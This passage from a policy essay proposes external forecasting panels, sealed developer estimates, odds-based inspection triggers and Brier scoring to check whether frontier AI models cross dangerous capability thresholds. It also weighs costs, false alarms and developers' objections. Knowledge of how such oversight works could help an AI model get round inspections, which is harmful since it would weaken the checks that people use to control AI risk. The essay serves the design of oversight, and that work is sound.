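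Paying 30 people for ten hours each at $150 an hour costs $45,000, but it avoids relying on one or two volunteers, as some of the Metaculus questions did. Private answers are also harder to manipulate than a market price. If five of the 30 conspired to answer 0%, the median would move down by at most five places in the ranked answers. This method is slower than a market. To protect secrets, the forecasters see only public documents and a few sample tasks, and nobody who works for the developer or on the test can take part. These restrictions make the forecasts less well informed.

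The developer seals its own answers on the same day, along with the level it expects to declare. The organizer scores the last question against this sealed level, so publishing the forecasts can't change the answer. If the developer later announces a different level, everyone can see the change and ask why.

The organizer publishes the forecasts a week later, well before the developer's risk report, so nobody can hide an inconvenient forecast or adjust it to match the official level. But newspapers may then report a 22% chance that a model is dangerous before anyone outside the company has tested it. The test takes four weeks, close to the 20 business days that the EU Code considers suitable for most evaluations.

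Suppose the test shows a gain of 18 points. The forecasters' probability of a crossing is now 40%, and the developer's is 10%. Under a rule set in advance, an inspection begins if all three of these conditions hold:

- The forecasters' odds are at least three times the developer's.
- The forecasters' probability is at least 10%.
- The developer is not already using the stricter safeguards.

The forecasters' odds are 0.67 (0.4 ÷ 0.6) and the developer's are 0.11 (0.1 ÷ 0.9), so the ratio is six and the inspection begins. If the test had been negative, the forecasters' 4% against the developer's 2% would not have triggered an inspection. The rule uses odds because the difference between 1% and 11% matters more for a decision about safeguards than the difference between 50% and 60%.

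Three inspectors then spend two weeks with the developer's test results, its staff and the model. They publish a probability and their reasons, but give dangerous details only to the government. If they need more time, the stricter safeguards apply until they finish. The inspection makes up for the forecasters' lack of private evidence, but it takes up the developer's staff time, may delay some users' access and lets three more people see material that could leak.

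Six months after release, the panel examines every inspected model and a random fifth of the others. Without that random sample, nobody would score the forecasts that led to no inspection. Suppose the panel decides that this model had not crossed the threshold. The forecasters' 40% gets a Brier score of 0.16 and the developer's 10% gets 0.01, where lower is better. One case is weak evidence, but if the two sides disagreed by this much every time, 10 to 13 independent cases would be enough to show at odds of 20 to 1 which was better calibrated. The panel may also consistently miss some things, so the organizer should occasionally compare its verdicts with a full laboratory trial.

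Credit ratings show why the money should come from a source the developer can't control. New York's law already charges large developers to help pay for oversight, according to MultiState. A similar levy could go into a common fund, and the organizer would choose the testers and inspectors. A compulsory levy would need legislation, and a voluntary one would last only as long as the companies agreed to pay.

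### Developers' objections

OpenAI accepts compulsory federal testing of the most capable models but does not want the testers to "approve or block deployments", as Transformer reports. The scheme in the example is mostly consistent with that position, because a large gap leads to an inspection and temporary safeguards but nobody can forbid the release. Critics could object that a developer might then ignore the inspectors. Publishing the inspectors' probability would make ignoring them embarrassing, but going further would require a law.

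A developer could also object that outsiders who have not seen its test results should not judge its models. That would be a good reason not to let a forecast set the risk level, but it is a weaker reason to refuse an inspection, in which the developer can show its evidence to people who will keep it confidential. If the evidence is as strong as the developer believes, the inspectors' estimate should be close to the developer's.

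Lawyers may worry most about the sealed probability, because a developer that wrote down 10% and released the model anyway would have created evidence for anyone who later sued it. The developer might therefore write 1%, whatever its staff believed, or refuse to take part. Scoring would need many cases to expose a habit of writing 1%. Lawmakers could protect estimates made in good faith, much as the EU Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

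Companies will also complain about false alarms, and there would be many. Suppose that 10 of 100 models that developers place below the threshold have actually crossed it, and that the rule flags six of those 10 and 15% of the other 90. That makes about 20 inspections, and in roughly two-thirds of them the developer would turn out to be right. This number is tolerable if an inspection takes two weeks and the developer can then remove the safeguards, but not if each inspection delays a release by months. The organizer could reduce false alarms by raising the required gap, but the rule would then miss more than four crossings.

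### Forecasts or more testing

With the example's numbers, a rule to inspect any model that tests positive would have led to the same decision without paying forecasters. In the replication studies, a rule based on p-values alone did about as well as the traders. To be worth paying, forecasters would have to notice things the test misses, such as signs that the developer's staff had found a better way to use the model.

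Forecasts compare better with inspections chosen at random. If forecasts cost $100,000 per model and an inspection costs $400,000, then for 100 models with the rates above, the forecasts and the 20 or so inspections would cost about $17.8 million and find six crossings. This excludes the cost of the outside test, which both approaches could use. The same money would pay for 44 random inspections, which would find four or five crossings. Forecasts would be better only if they flagged more than about 43% of the crossings without raising more false alarms than assumed here, and nobody has measured those rates for AI models.

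Inspectors may not need to choose which models to inspect. If the leading developers released 20 models a year, inspecting all of them would cost $8 million and take about 120 weeks of one person's work. METR alone has raised commitments for several times that much money. Deeper inspections, such as METR's study of Anthropic, need many more skilled people, so forecasts are more likely to be useful for deciding where to carry those out first.

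Models that don't exist yet can't be tested, which is why the EU Code asks for estimated dates as well as evaluations. Outsiders also need the developer's permission to test or inspect a model before release unless a law requires access, as METR found when Anthropic dropped one of its planned checks. Outsiders don't need permission to publish a forecast about an unreleased model, or to score that forecast once they can test the model themselves.
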